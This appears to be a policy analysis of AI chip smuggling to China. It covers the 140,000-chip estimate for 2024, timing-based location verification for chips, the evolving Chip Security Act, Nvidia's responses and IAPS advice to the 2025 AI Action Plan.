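In 2023 the press mostly described sales of tens of chips at a time. In the summer of 2024 The Wall Street Journal, The New York Times, The Information and the Financial Times published evidence of large-scale smuggling, with some brokers selling hundreds or thousands of chips. In the best-documented case, a company in eastern China ordered about 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million, through a broker in Malaysia who helped it set up a shell company there. The New York Times reported another order worth $103 million.

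The typical price in these reports was about 1.3 times the manufacturer's suggested price. The 2023 report was roughly right about the cost of the shell-company route, but its forecast of the volume was far too low if the later estimate is even roughly correct. The forecast implies only about a 4 per cent chance of more than 140,000 chips in 2025, while Grunewald and Fist's central estimate for 2024 was 140,000.

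### How the authors reached 140,000

Grunewald and Fist published the new estimate in June 2025, again through CNAS, with funding from Open Philanthropy. They begin with four arguments that smuggling must be substantial. China has a long record of evading US export rules. Its AI developers strongly prefer American chips, and of 22 notable models developed only in China, two were trained on Chinese chips. Journalists had found large smuggling deals. Chinese websites carried many advertisements for banned chips.

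The argument from preference is weaker than it looks. Chinese developers could legally buy Nvidia's slowed-down chips for most of that period, so a model trained on American hardware isn't evidence of smuggling.

The authors searched three Chinese websites for advertisements and found 57 listings for servers and 75 for individual chips. Where sellers said how much stock they had, the average was about 1,200 chips for a server listing and 400 for a chip listing. Applying those averages to every listing gives 57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400, or about 98,000 chips, which is presumably the source of the paper's statement that the listings imply a stock of around 100,000. But only one of the websites gave stock figures, some listings were probably fake, and sellers have an incentive to exaggerate. The authors treat the listings mainly as proof that a market exists.

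The 140,000 figure comes from a separate simulation. It uses the same two routes as the 2023 report but estimates the shell-company route by counting sellers in China, whereas the earlier report counted distributors abroad.

**The shell-company route.** The Wall Street Journal had found about 70 sellers openly advertising banned Nvidia chips online, and the authors found a similar number in their own searches. They thought the true figure could be half or double that, and set a 90 per cent range of 38 to 150 sellers. They used a range of 17 to 1,000 chips a month for sales per seller.

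To estimate smuggling through cloud companies acting as fronts, the authors counted about ten medium-sized cloud providers in each of Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam. They assumed that no more than a quarter were fronts, which gave one to ten companies. Each front would buy 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year, few enough to avoid news coverage, and would divert 40 to 99 per cent of them.

Almost all the press reports described something like the shell-company route, so the authors gave a 75 per cent chance that it was the only major route in 2024 and a 20 per cent chance that smugglers used both routes. They gave the remaining 5 per cent to the possibility that the whole framework was wrong.

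The simulation draws a random value for every input, calculates a total, and repeats this many times. The totals ranged from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, with a median of about 140,000.

Multiplying the middle values of the ranges gives close to the same answer. The middle of the range for sellers is about 75, and the middle for monthly sales is about 130, using the geometric mean of 17 and 1,000. Multiplying 75 × 130 × 12 gives 117,000 chips a year. The same method gives somewhat under 70,000 for the cloud-front route. Smugglers use both routes in a minority of simulation runs, and adding the cloud-front chips in those runs raises the overall median from 117,000 towards the published figure.

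### One assumption does most of the work

Changing one input while keeping the other at its middle value shows that the width of the range comes mainly from sales per seller.

| Sellers | Chips per seller per month | Chips per year |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 130 | 117,000 |
| 38 | 130 | 59,000 |
| 150 | 130 | 234,000 |
| 75 | 17 | 15,000 |
| 75 | 1,000 | 900,000 |

Moving from the lowest to the highest number of sellers multiplies the total by four, while moving from the lowest to the highest monthly sales multiplies it by nearly 60. Dropping the cloud-front route would only lower the central figure to about 117,000. Counting only the 25 sellers that The Wall Street Journal verified would lower it to 39,000, a large change but small compared with the uncertainty about sales.

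The evidence on sales is also the thinnest. Grunewald and Fist write that press reports suggest an average of about 200 chips per seller per year, or 17 a month, which is the bottom of the range in their model. At that rate, 75 sellers would move only 15,000 chips a year. They go much higher because reporters had found single deals of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and because the press may have missed the biggest smugglers entirely. Those are fair reasons for a long upper tail but weaker ones for a middle value nearly eight times the reported average, especially as Grunewald and Fist also say that reporters are more likely to notice large orders. If "per year" is a slip for "per month", the objection disappears and the total comes to 180,000. Either way, this is the first number to check when judging whether 140,000 is too high.

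Other errors could make the estimate too high or too low. The model counts the same chip more than once if Chinese dealers buy from one another, and it misses the biggest buyers if they deal directly with suppliers and never look at an advertisement. The authors expect that they have understated the difficulty of smuggling, because they concentrated on how it could succeed rather than how it could fail.

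They acknowledge most of this and call the result an extrapolation from known cases, made for lack of better data. But they sometimes make stronger claims than their model supports. For example, they write that the evidence "strongly suggests" at least 100,000 chips were smuggled, while in their simulation that is only more likely than not.

Even at the median estimate, smuggling would not have been China's main source of computing power. The authors compared smuggled chips with Nvidia's legal H20 sales and with Huawei's Ascend chips. They thought Taiwanese production alone could account for around a million Ascend chips. Their median estimate was that smuggling supplied about 10 per cent of the capacity for training models that China acquired in 2024 and 6 per cent of the capacity for running them. The ranges were 1 to 40 per cent for training and 1 to 30 per cent for running models, so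 smuggling could have been anything from a nuisance to a serious failure of the controls.

### The six recommendations of 2025

Grunewald and Fist concluded that the government should above all collect better information. They addressed their proposals to several different bodies:

1. **AI chip companies and their distributors** should check their customers more thoroughly, demand the same of the firms they sell to, and tell BIS what they are doing.
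2. **BIS** should require a notification whenever controlled chips change owner or location abroad.
3. **Chip designers** should add software that lets an owner prove that a chip isn't in China, and BIS could make such proof a condition of export.
4. **The Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies** should investigate smuggling networks together and share leads with BIS.
5. **Congress** should authorise rewards for informants, and allow private citizens to sue violators on the government's behalf.
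6. **Congress** should grant the White House's request for a larger BIS budget.

The proposal to BIS is the most developed, with draft regulatory text in an appendix. The text is adapted from an existing reporting rule for thermal imaging cameras, and BIS could adopt it without new powers or money. The new rule would apply to transfers of more than 100 items in any three months. The previous owner would have to report the serial numbers, the new owner and the new location by the end of the following month.

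This is a scaled-down version of the 2023 chip registry, with no random inspections. Software would do much of the checking instead. The weakness is that a smuggler won't file an honest notification. The authors reply that failing to report would be a violation, for which BIS could blacklist a distributor and ask Nvidia to stop supplying it.

Better checks by companies would face a similar difficulty, because most diversion probably happens after a distributor has resold the chips. Grunewald and Fist think Nvidia could still make a large difference, since it dominates the market and could refuse to supply partners who don't cooperate.

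### Cases and denials

Criminal cases and press investigations can show that smuggling happened, but they are much less useful for measuring it because they cover only what somebody found. In the biggest criminal case in the 2025 paper, Singaporean authorities arrested three people early that year on suspicion of misrepresenting the final destination of AI servers shipped to Malaysia. Prosecutors said the case involved $390 million of transactions. At $50,000 per chip, the price in the 2,400-chip order, that would be about 7,800 chips.

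The three large deals that reporters found bring the total to about 17,000 chips. If all of them reached China in 2024, which nobody has established, the known cases would exceed the low end of the estimated range but equal only about an eighth of the median of 140,000. Most of the 140,000 chips are therefore inferred from the size of the market and cannot be connected to any particular deal.

Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that nearly 9,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, had gone to Russia through one Indian pharmaceutical company within six months. This supports the authors' view that large shipments are feasible, though these chips don't count toward the total for China.

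Several of the reported smuggling routes involve servers built by Supermicro, which was Nvidia's largest customer among server makers. People in the trade told the Financial Times that merchants in Malaysia, Japan and Indonesia often shipped Supermicro servers or Nvidia chips to Hong Kong and then took them across the border. A smuggler told The Information that he got thousands of chips from companies such as Dell and Supermicro through personal connections with their sales staff. Supermicro said it followed all US export control requirements. Both accounts could be true if the sales staff didn't know who the real buyer was.

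Nvidia responded similarly to the 2024 reports, saying that it insisted that its customers and partners obey all export restrictions and that illicit trade "would be a burden on our business, not a benefit". Widespread smuggling could indeed hurt Nvidia by leading BIS to close other markets to it. But Nvidia earns the same money from a chip whether the buyer keeps it or sends it to China, and it has little legal incentive to investigate.

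Nvidia had a better answer on Singapore. Grunewald and Fist note that the country accounted for 18 per cent of the company's revenue in its 2025 financial year, although South-East Asia has few AI companies, and infer that a reasonable share of the chips was meant for China. Nvidia explained in its annual report that customers used Singapore for billing, and that less than 2 per cent of its revenue came from goods shipped there. Grunewald and Fist put this in a footnote, but it weakens their argument more than that placement suggests, because invoices sent to Singapore don't show where the chips went.

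By December 2026, Jensen Huang had admitted under oath that some Nvidia chips had reached China, which made it hard to argue that no chips were being diverted. The 2023 report helps to explain how he could still maintain that Nvidia had obeyed the law. Under the rules at the time, Nvidia needed no licence to sell to a distributor or cloud company in most of the likely transit countries. If the customer then sent the chips to China, the customer broke the law.

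The accusations against Megaspeed, the Singapore data-centre company, are more directly relevant to the estimate. As a real data-centre business that buys Nvidia chips in bulk, Megaspeed resembles the cloud fronts in the model. Grunewald and Fist gave these only a 20 per cent chance of having operated in 2024. If investigators show that Megaspeed's chips physically went to China that year, the cloud-front route should be given a higher probability. Treating both routes as certain would raise the central figure to 180,000 chips or more.

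The estimate for 2024 should not be applied unchanged to later years, because Grunewald and Aird expected smuggling to shrink when China could legally buy more and better chips. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 chips for sale to China, about six times the central estimate for smuggling in 2024, though approved chips may not have been delivered. Smugglers still have a market for chips that remain banned. By early 2025 reporters had already found Chinese buyers ordering Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

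### How the work travelled

In February 2024, CNAS, the older think tank, cited both 2023 smuggling papers in its comments to the government on the US chip rule (CNAS 2024). CNAS thereby referred officials to the research, but the comments don't show that any of them used it.

A more suggestive case came two months later, at a Senate hearing on export enforcement in April 2024. According to Grunewald and Fist, then-Senator Mitt Romney mentioned an idea similar to the chip registry. He could have drawn on the two 2023 papers, which had both proposed a registry six months before. But Grunewald and Fist claim only that the ideas were similar, and officials had long required reports on exports of other sensitive goods.

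The estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips came out in June 2025, too late to have prompted that year's two smuggling bills. Senators had introduced the bill on rewards for informants in April, and members of both chambers had introduced the bill on location checks in May. Grunewald and Fist cite both bills in their recommendations. If IAPS influenced how the bills began, it did so through earlier work or private advice. The estimate could only have helped the case for passing them.

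## Checking where a chip is: location verification and the Chip Security Act

One of the six measures that Grunewald and Fist asked for in 2025 was software that lets an owner prove a chip is outside China. Two of Grunewald's colleagues, Asher Brass and Onni Aarne, had already described how this could work in IAPS's 2024 paper *Location Verification for AI Chips*. They argued that chip companies could add a location check through software alone, and thought it would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. In May 2025 members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would make location checks a condition of exporting advanced AI chips.

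### How a reply time limits the distance

To check a chip's location, a trusted server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its own secret key and sends it back. The landmark then checks the signature and measures how long the exchange took. Nobody can prepare the answer in advance, because the number is new each time.

No signal travels faster than light, so the round-trip time t puts an upper limit on the distance d between the chip and the landmark:

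d ≤ v × t / 2

Here v is the speed of the signal, and dividing by two accounts for the round trip. Light travels about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre.

Suppose a landmark in Singapore receives a chip's signed reply 4 milliseconds after sending a request. Even if the signals travelled at the full speed of light, the chip can be no more than 300 × 4 / 2 = 600 km away. That range includes Kuala Lumpur but no part of China. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, would need at least 17 milliseconds to reply, or 26 over fibre.

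A smuggler can delay a chip's reply, but that only makes the chip look farther from Singapore, when he wants it to look closer. This makes it much easier to prove that a chip is outside China than to find a chip that could be anywhere in the world. Brass and Aarne thought the first kind of check was probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible, but that the second still had several unsolved difficulties.

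They illustrated the method with real network measurements. A message from a data centre in Tokyo took 4.665 milliseconds to reach Osaka one way, which at fibre speed puts the sender within 933 km and makes a location in China implausible. A message from Shanghai took 24.24 milliseconds, which puts the sender within 4,848 km. Shanghai is less than a third of that distance from Osaka, but internet traffic takes detours and waits in queues. A slow reply therefore means that the regulator can't rule out China and should look further, but it doesn't prove that the chip is there.

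Detours can also stop honest owners from proving where their chips are. If the regulator calculates with the speed of light in a vacuum, no smuggler can beat the limit, but many chips close to a landmark will reply too slowly to show that they are close. Brass and Aarne thought this might happen in more than half of cases, based on "a moderate amount of experimentation". If the regulator uses the speed of light in fibre instead, more honest owners will pass, but someone with a fast radio or laser link could in principle cheat.

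The two authors also worried about dark fibre, spare cable that a company can lease to avoid congestion on the public internet. Dark fibre is a serious problem for methods that use typical internet speeds to convert delay into distance. It should matter less for the anti-smuggling check, because a signal in a leased cable still can't travel faster than light does in fibre. Even with the best cable, a chip in Shenzhen would need 26 milliseconds to answer a signal from Singapore.

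Verifying a chip's location is harder near a border. Hanoi is only about 150 km from China, so a landmark there would need the chip's answer within about one millisecond, including the time the chip takes to sign it. Brass and Aarne thought that several landmarks would be enough for each of Africa, Australia, the Americas and Western Europe. In East Asia and parts of South-East Asia, a single landmark might cover only one large city or its surrounding region.

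### What a passing reply proves

A quick, correctly signed reply proves that something holding the chip's key, normally the chip itself, was near the landmark at that moment. But in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel warn that an attacker with physical access might extract the key, put it in a cheap device in Singapore and run the chip in Shenzhen. They propose recognising each chip by the physical peculiarities of its hardware. Their prototype identified chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy, though only in small-scale tests.

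Attackers could also take control of a landmark and make it report false times. Brass and Aarne cite an experiment in which controlling a third of the landmarks moved the estimated location by about 700 km. They advise caution about placing landmarks in China, where the army could reach them. The anti-smuggling check doesn't need any landmarks there.

Even a location check that works perfectly doesn't show who is using a chip. If a Chinese company rents computing power in Malaysia, the chips would pass because they are in Malaysia. Chips also can't respond while they are being shipped. If one stops responding after installation, smugglers may have taken it, but it may also have broken down or lost its connection. Brass and Aarne therefore wanted to combine location checks with a central registry of chips, so that officials would know which chips should be responding and from where.

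They compared an imperfect check to an email spam filter, which catches careless senders but misses some clever ones. They expected such a check to deter most companies that are willing to cheat but afraid of being caught. A hostile government that didn't mind being caught could probably get around it, at some extra cost. That is a sensible standard for an anti-smuggling measure, since the brokers and shell companies in the press reports had strong reasons to stay hidden.

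### Why not use GPS?

Satellite positioning is accurate to within 3 to 100 metres, while timing a chip's reply locates it only to within 10 to 1,000 km. Brass and Aarne still preferred timing because GPS signals can be faked, and one research team built a device that does this for about $200. Metal and electrical interference in data centres may also prevent a chip from receiving a satellite signal.

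Another option is to work out a chip's location from nearby phone masts, wifi networks or its internet address. In cities this is usually accurate to between 50 and 500 metres. But a chip would typically need an antenna, and one researcher showed how to fake such a location for less than $120. Newer GPS receivers that resist fake signals need extra hardware that is unlikely to fit on an AI chip. Encrypted satellite signals might solve the problem, but they are mostly for military use.

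Timing-based location checks probably need no new hardware. Brass and Aarne thought the security features already in Nvidia's H100 could support them after a firmware update. Export officials mostly need to know which country a chip is in, so they can accept a less precise signal if it is harder to fake.

The cost estimate looks less reliable. In 2024 Brass and Aarne expected to need several dozen landmarks at most, each costing up to $3,000 to install and up to $6,500 a year to run. Three dozen at those prices would cost $810,000 over three years, consistent with their estimated total of under $1 million. But Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives a later IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. A demonstration on H100 chips used Google's existing cloud servers as landmarks,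 so the government might not have to buy its own. Even $12.5 million is less than 3 per cent of the $450 million the White House requested for BIS for 2027.

### The 2026 guide

By the summer of 2026 IAPS was presenting timing as one method among several. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a guide for policymakers co-written by Avellar (2026), covers only measures that could be in place within about a year. It deals separately with where chips are, who has them and what they are doing.

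Inspectors can locate chips by visiting the data centre. Avellar considers this effective but expensive, and would reserve it for high-risk exports. A video call in which an auditor directs the camera takes fewer people, but the owner could stage the scene or feed in AI-generated pictures. Timing checks are relatively cheap and produce results almost immediately, though they reveal little about chips in transit or storage. She suggests using timing checks first, then sending inspectors or asking for video when a result looks wrong.

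Exporters could run automated searches of company filings for buyers' hidden links to restricted firms. This helps before a sale but can't monitor the buyer afterwards. Exporters could also compare a customer's stated use for the chips with public records of its business. A company that claims to develop drugs but orders thousands of training chips would at least have to explain why it needs them.

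BIS, the exporter or an independent auditor could carry out any of these checks. Avellar doesn't expect BIS to do most of the work, because it has a small budget and outdated technology. BIS would have to accredit the auditors, under a system that Aarne and Grunewald have proposed but that doesn't exist yet. This plan is more cautious than the 2024 paper's, and more useful to an agency that has to choose between methods.

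### Chips that report and chips that refuse to work

Location verification is among the mildest of the hardware-enabled mechanisms because it only provides information, and people decide how to respond. Brass and Aarne also discuss region locking, in which a chip stops working if it can't confirm its location, much as some printer cartridges stop working outside their sales region. A milder version slows the connections between chips until the owner provides an explanation, which would hinder the training of a large model.

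*Secure, Governable Chips*, which Aarne wrote with two CNAS researchers, discusses operating licences that a chip would need to keep running. In 2024, Tao Burga, an IAPS fellow, co-wrote another CNAS paper on securing AI chips. Researchers have also considered such mechanisms for purposes well beyond stopping smuggling. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) examines ten ways of detecting secret training runs or data centres that break a treaty, some of which depend on rules about the hardware. Avellar sees export enforcement as a chance to test methods that a future AI agreement might need.

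This wider interest makes the politics more difficult, because a country that buys chips with a location check has to trust that the United States won't later add a remote shutdown. Some supporters openly hope for more than a location check. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act, plans to propose a stricter bill in 2027. It would require licences to operate advanced processors, and each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting.

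### The Chip Security Act, from 2025 to 2026

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the *Chip Security Act* on 8 May 2025. Representative Bill Huizenga, also a Republican, introduced the House version a week later with Foster, a Democrat, and six other members from both parties.

Cotton's text gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require that exported AI chips carry mechanisms that "implement location verification". It allowed any technique that was feasible when the bill became law. Companies with export permission would have to tell BIS promptly if they had credible information that a chip had been moved, transferred to someone else or tampered with. Commerce could also keep a record of every exported chip, its location and its user, much like the registry in the 2023 smuggling papers.

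The bill also directed Commerce to study stronger mechanisms within a year, namely ways to check what a chip is computing and to change how illegally acquired chips function. If Commerce found any of these methods appropriate, it would have to require them within another two years.

House staff marked up a very different version that summer. The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Chip Security Act* (2025), dated 15 July, doubled the first deadline to a year, removed the studies of computing checks and altered functions, and added a statement that nothing in the Act directed Commerce to require a kill switch. The main clause still called for location verification, but a new definition accepted on-site audits, certifications from American companies and "ping-based location verification". A House amendment dated 29 August kept the one-year deadline (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025).

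FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, endorsed the bill on 25 March 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a substitute text the next day. The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* records the vote as 42 to 0.

Reports differ on what the committee passed. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, based on a press release from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, states that the bill mandates location verification. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the committee's text at length, and the quotations don't support that. Commerce would have to require a mechanism that "enables reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted". Either audits or pings would qualify, and Commerce would choose between them. Rehman is a blogger who says she has no legal experience,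 but the wording she quotes closely matches Huizenga's later amendment.

The press release is right only in the loose sense that an auditor who counts chips in a data centre verifies their location. Location verification as IAPS uses the term, a technical check on the chip itself, changed from a requirement in 2025 to an option in 2026.

Huizenga offered a longer version for the annual defence bill on 28 June 2026. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), Commerce would first spend up to 210 days studying possible mechanisms, and any later requirements would have to match its own recommendations. Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies, but it couldn't use the section to require physical changes to hardware. Chips inside the United States would be exempt.

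The amendment also let Commerce waive the whole scheme after consulting three other departments and giving Congress 30 days' notice. Commerce would have to find that the mechanisms placed an undue burden on American competitiveness, that they were inconsistent with national security, and that its existing powers couldn't deal with competition from foreign chips. That test is demanding on paper, but an administration that disliked the scheme could more easily weaken it by choosing the least intrusive mechanism.

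| Version | What exported chips need | Methods named | Deadline for the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced, May 2025 | Mechanisms that implement location verification | None | 180 days |
| House draft, July 2025 | Mechanisms that implement location verification | Audits, company certifications, pings, others | One year |
| House committee, March 2026 | A mechanism that reliably shows illegal diversion | Audits, pings, others | One year |
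| Huizenga amendment, June 2026 | The same, within Commerce's own recommendations | Audits, company attestations, pings, others | One year |
| Defence bill, as reported in December 2026 | Location tracking or inventory monitoring | Final text unpublished on 4 December | Final text unpublished on 4 December |

In November the scandal around Nvidia increased the pressure to keep the Act in the defence bill. Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen (2026) reported in *UPDATE 6-US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO* that Cotton had called on Congress to pass the Act and that Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming Speaker, wanted "ironclad" legislation in the defence bill. They described the Act as requiring chipmakers to track their processors. About a week later, a Reuters story in The Standard, *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, described it in almost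 the same way.

Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* gives a different and more precise account. The version that congressional leaders had approved by 4 December would direct Commerce to require "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism". The "or" is consistent with the spring and summer texts, which would let a company account for its chips without any signal from them. If the final text keeps the "or", Senator Elizabeth Warren's summary that every chip leaving the country should be "tagged" overstates what the law would require.

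Rehman objects that the new version's audit requirement is too weak. The bill calls for "periodic" audits, and she points out that inspectors have to come at random or at very short notice, or the owner can prepare for them. Random selection was also essential to the inspection scheme in the 2023 smuggling papers. Commerce could still require surprise visits in its regulations.

Her complaint about the longer deadlines is less convincing. She blames industry pressure for the change from 180 days to a year, and she may be right. But Avellar, who wants stronger enforcement, also treats about a year as a short time to put these methods into practice. The further delay for stronger mechanisms is harder to defend. In Rehman's worst case, they would arrive about four years after the Act became law, and the committee text changed that step from required to optional.

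### Can it be done?

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Trade groups also wanted more years of study. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigned for the bill, replied that Nvidia had described software-based location verification as "technically feasible to develop".

Foster later gave a blunter account of Nvidia's view. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that he told MIT Technology Review on 12 November that Nvidia's representatives had responded to the proposal in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia didn't answer requests to confirm it. As a sponsor, Foster benefits if people believe his account, but Nvidia's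 later conduct makes it easier to believe.

Chips can already prove their identity remotely, and the H100 demonstration shows that software can time their replies. Running the system across hundreds of data centres with few false alarms is harder. Brass and Aarne left open where to put the landmarks, who should operate them and how to manage the keys. The industry's doubts on those points are reasonable, but they support a trial more than years of delay. In September 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that pings were the cheapest of the bill's options, according to Infobae.

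### Would it make chips less secure?

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warned that American and allied buyers would get the same chips as everyone else. A hacker who found a flaw in the mechanism could use it to locate chips in military systems or, worse, disable them. The group pointed to the Senate bill's study of ways to alter how chips function.

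Supporters replied that the check extends a feature that cloud companies already use to confirm a chip's configuration, and so needs no new hardware. That is a good answer to the claim that it would create a new hardware flaw, but new software can have flaws too. Congress gave a stronger answer in later versions of the bill, which dropped the study of altered functions and specify that nothing in them directs Commerce to require a kill switch or to seriously weaken a chip's cybersecurity. So the fear of remote shutdown applies much more to Cotton's original bill than to the 2026 versions. Someone could still steal location data, and Nvidia might install the same software on all its chips, even though Huizenga's amendment exempts those in the United States.

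### Would foreign customers still buy?

Foreign buyers may not want chips that report their location to an American company or agency, and some might turn to Huawei. The Center for AI Safety argued that location checks would have the opposite effect. At present BIS can either restrict sales to many countries and drive buyers to Chinese suppliers, or allow the sales and risk diversion. If BIS could verify where chips were, it could approve more exports.

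rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* develops the same idea into a policy, with lighter controls on chips that include security features. Burga, by then at the Institute for Progress, told Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* that with verification technology "you can have your cake and eat it too". The argument depends on a reward that the bill doesn't guarantee. Cotton's text hoped for "increased flexibility in export controls", and the later versions ask Commerce only for recommendations. Foreign customers would have to accept the checks first and trust Washington to relax the rules afterwards.

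Privacy is a smaller problem. Timing a chip's reply locates it only to within hundreds of kilometres and reveals nothing about the work it is doing. Brass and Aarne describe the method as a way for owners to prove a claim about their own chips. A foreign government that already knows the locations of its data centres is more likely to worry about what the US government might add to the software in a later update.

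Sam Winter-Levy, quoted in Transformer, argued that location checks make sense only while the US government wants to keep chips from China, and that it might not want this for much longer. Commerce's approvals of chip sales to Chinese buyers made this a fair concern, but the November rule and the three bills have weakened it for now.

### Nvidia changes its position

Nvidia had been building a tracking tool while its trade association questioned whether tracking was possible. In December 2025, Nvidia presented Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. According to Infobae, the company confirmed to Reuters that the tool could show which country a chip was in, but wouldn't say whether it would help against smuggling.

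In October 2026 Nvidia still dismissed the need for location verification. The company told MIT Technology Review that the diversion officials and journalists had found was insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already had. That claim covers only detected cases, whereas Grunewald and Fist's estimate includes undetected smuggling and is many times larger and far less certain.

On 30 November, a day before Jensen Huang's closed-door testimony to the House, Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign cloud providers to use Fleet Intelligence. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the tool would verify the identity and location of the providers' chips for Commerce Department audits. It already covered more than 100,000 data-centre processors. Nvidia also promised to visit customers after delivery to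 check that the chips were still there.

The timing suggests that political pressure strongly influenced the decision. The announcement made it very hard for the industry to keep arguing that tracking was infeasible, at least for large, cooperative customers. It also gave Nvidia a chance to show that the law could rely on a tool the company already had. But the requirement applies to specialist AI cloud companies. Grunewald and Fist thought most smuggling in 2024 went through shell companies and distributors, which a rule for cloud providers wouldn't reach. The requirement would be more useful against a company like Megaspeed, if the accusations against it are true.

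### Does the Act reflect IAPS's research?

IAPS published its location paper in 2024, before Cotton introduced the bill, so its claim to have influenced the bill is consistent with the timing. Its smuggling research was also circulating before the June 2025 report. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, published while that report was still in preparation, repeats an estimate that Grunewald had given to The Economist.

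The May 2025 text contains little that points to Brass and Aarne in particular, since it would require location verification but doesn't mention landmarks or reply times. The House draft of July 2025 is much closer to the IAPS design. It includes the design's main parts, which are pings through a "trusted, landmark server" and secure software or firmware, and the quoted phrase remains in Huizenga's amendment of June 2026. The later ban on requiring physical changes to hardware also suits a software-based method, although chip companies had their own reasons for wanting the ban.

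But IAPS didn't invent this vocabulary. Brass and Aarne took the method from research on locating cloud data, and they cite a 2013 paper by Gondree and Peterson that anticipates much of the anti-smuggling check. They credit the idea of a chip registry to Shavit (2023) and Baker (2023). *Chip Wall*, a law-journal note by Shao (2026), sorts location methods into the same three classes as the IAPS paper, but those classes also come from earlier computing research. A congressional aide who knew that literature, or had talked to an engineer who did, could have written the landmark clause without reading anything by IAPS.

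Other organizations also promoted the idea in Washington. The Center for AI Safety campaigned for the bill. Companies that sell location technology had a commercial interest in it, and ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* predicted that location checks would become the main way of complying.

The bill's sponsors credit sources other than IAPS. In a press release carried by Asianet Newsable, the Select Committee presents the bill as a response to its own report on DeepSeek's use of restricted Nvidia chips. Its chairman, John Moolenaar, says the bill fits the White House's AI Action Plan, but the plan appeared two months after the bill and so can't have inspired it. Neither statement rules out a contribution from IAPS.

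IAPS can fairly say that the Act reflects its research, in the sense that the bill accepts the method the IAPS paper recommended as one way to comply. The public record doesn't show that IAPS caused this. The best evidence that it did is the landmark clause, but under the wording reported in December, an exporter might be able to comply with the law without ever pinging a chip.

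## Advice to the White House: the AI Action Plan of July 2025

IAPS raised location verification with the White House as well as with Congress. In March 2025, two months before Senator Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, it recommended that the government study the method. In July, the White House used its AI Action Plan to tell officials to explore it. In its review of the year, IAPS said it had contributed to the plan, "with recommendations reflected in provisions on location verification and R&D priorities". This claim is easier to check than the one about the bill, because IAPS gave its advice in writing and the government published that advice.

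### Ten thousand comments

On 23 January 2025 Trump ordered his staff to write a plan for keeping the United States ahead in AI. He put his science adviser, his national security adviser and his AI and crypto czar in charge. The czar was David Sacks, the critic of the "Doomer Industrial Complex", so he was unlikely to favour a proposal just because it came from IAPS.

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) then invited advice from the public. The Federal Register's *Request for Information* (2025) set a deadline of 15 March and a limit of 15 pages. Respondents had to agree that officials could reuse the contents of their submissions "without attribution", so officials' failure to mention IAPS is only weak evidence that they didn't use its advice.

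The White House (2025) released the comments in April. NITRD's official collection, *Comments Received in Response to*, contains 10,068. More than 9,000 came from individuals, according to IAPP's *AI in every home*, an analysis from an association of privacy professionals. Nearly all of these individuals were worried about AI companies training models on copyrighted work. The plan has nothing on copyright, so the White House evidently didn't choose topics by how many comments raised them.

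Only about 755 comments came from companies, non-profits, universities and other organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CNAS, according to Just Security. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that also submitted comments, built a database of the individual recommendations and said at its launch that it had used AI to extract them. Digital Government Hub's *AI Action Plan Database* (2025) puts the number of recommendations at more than 4,700. With so many, almost any passage in a 28-page plan will resemble one of them.

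The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July. It has three parts, on innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security. "Strengthen AI Compute Export Control Enforcement" is one of seven headings in the last part. Trump also signed three executive orders, on "woke AI", permits for data centres and exports of American AI. Unlike the plan, the orders bind federal agencies, but none of them was about smuggling.

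### What IAPS asked for and what the plan contains

IAPS submitted its comments on 14 March, a day before the deadline. *Shaping America's AI Future* names nine contributors, including Grunewald, Brass and Aarne, whose research on smuggling and location checks supplied much of the comments' section on chips. That section takes up only about two of the 14 pages in *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025). The rest is mostly about making American AI secure and reliable and testing models for dangerous abilities.

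The plan's wording matches some of these requests much better than others. The text compared here is the copy in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws and policies.

| Subject | What IAPS requested in March | What the plan contains | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location checks | A feasibility study of the timing method | An instruction to explore location features | Close in aim, loose in detail |
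| Intelligence on smuggling | Intelligence agencies share leads with BIS | Commerce works with intelligence officials on enforcement | Close |
| Tests for national-security risks | A centre of expertise within Commerce | Tests led by a centre within Commerce | Close |
| Research priorities | Five areas, including AI agents and hardware security | Interpretability, control and robustness | Loose |
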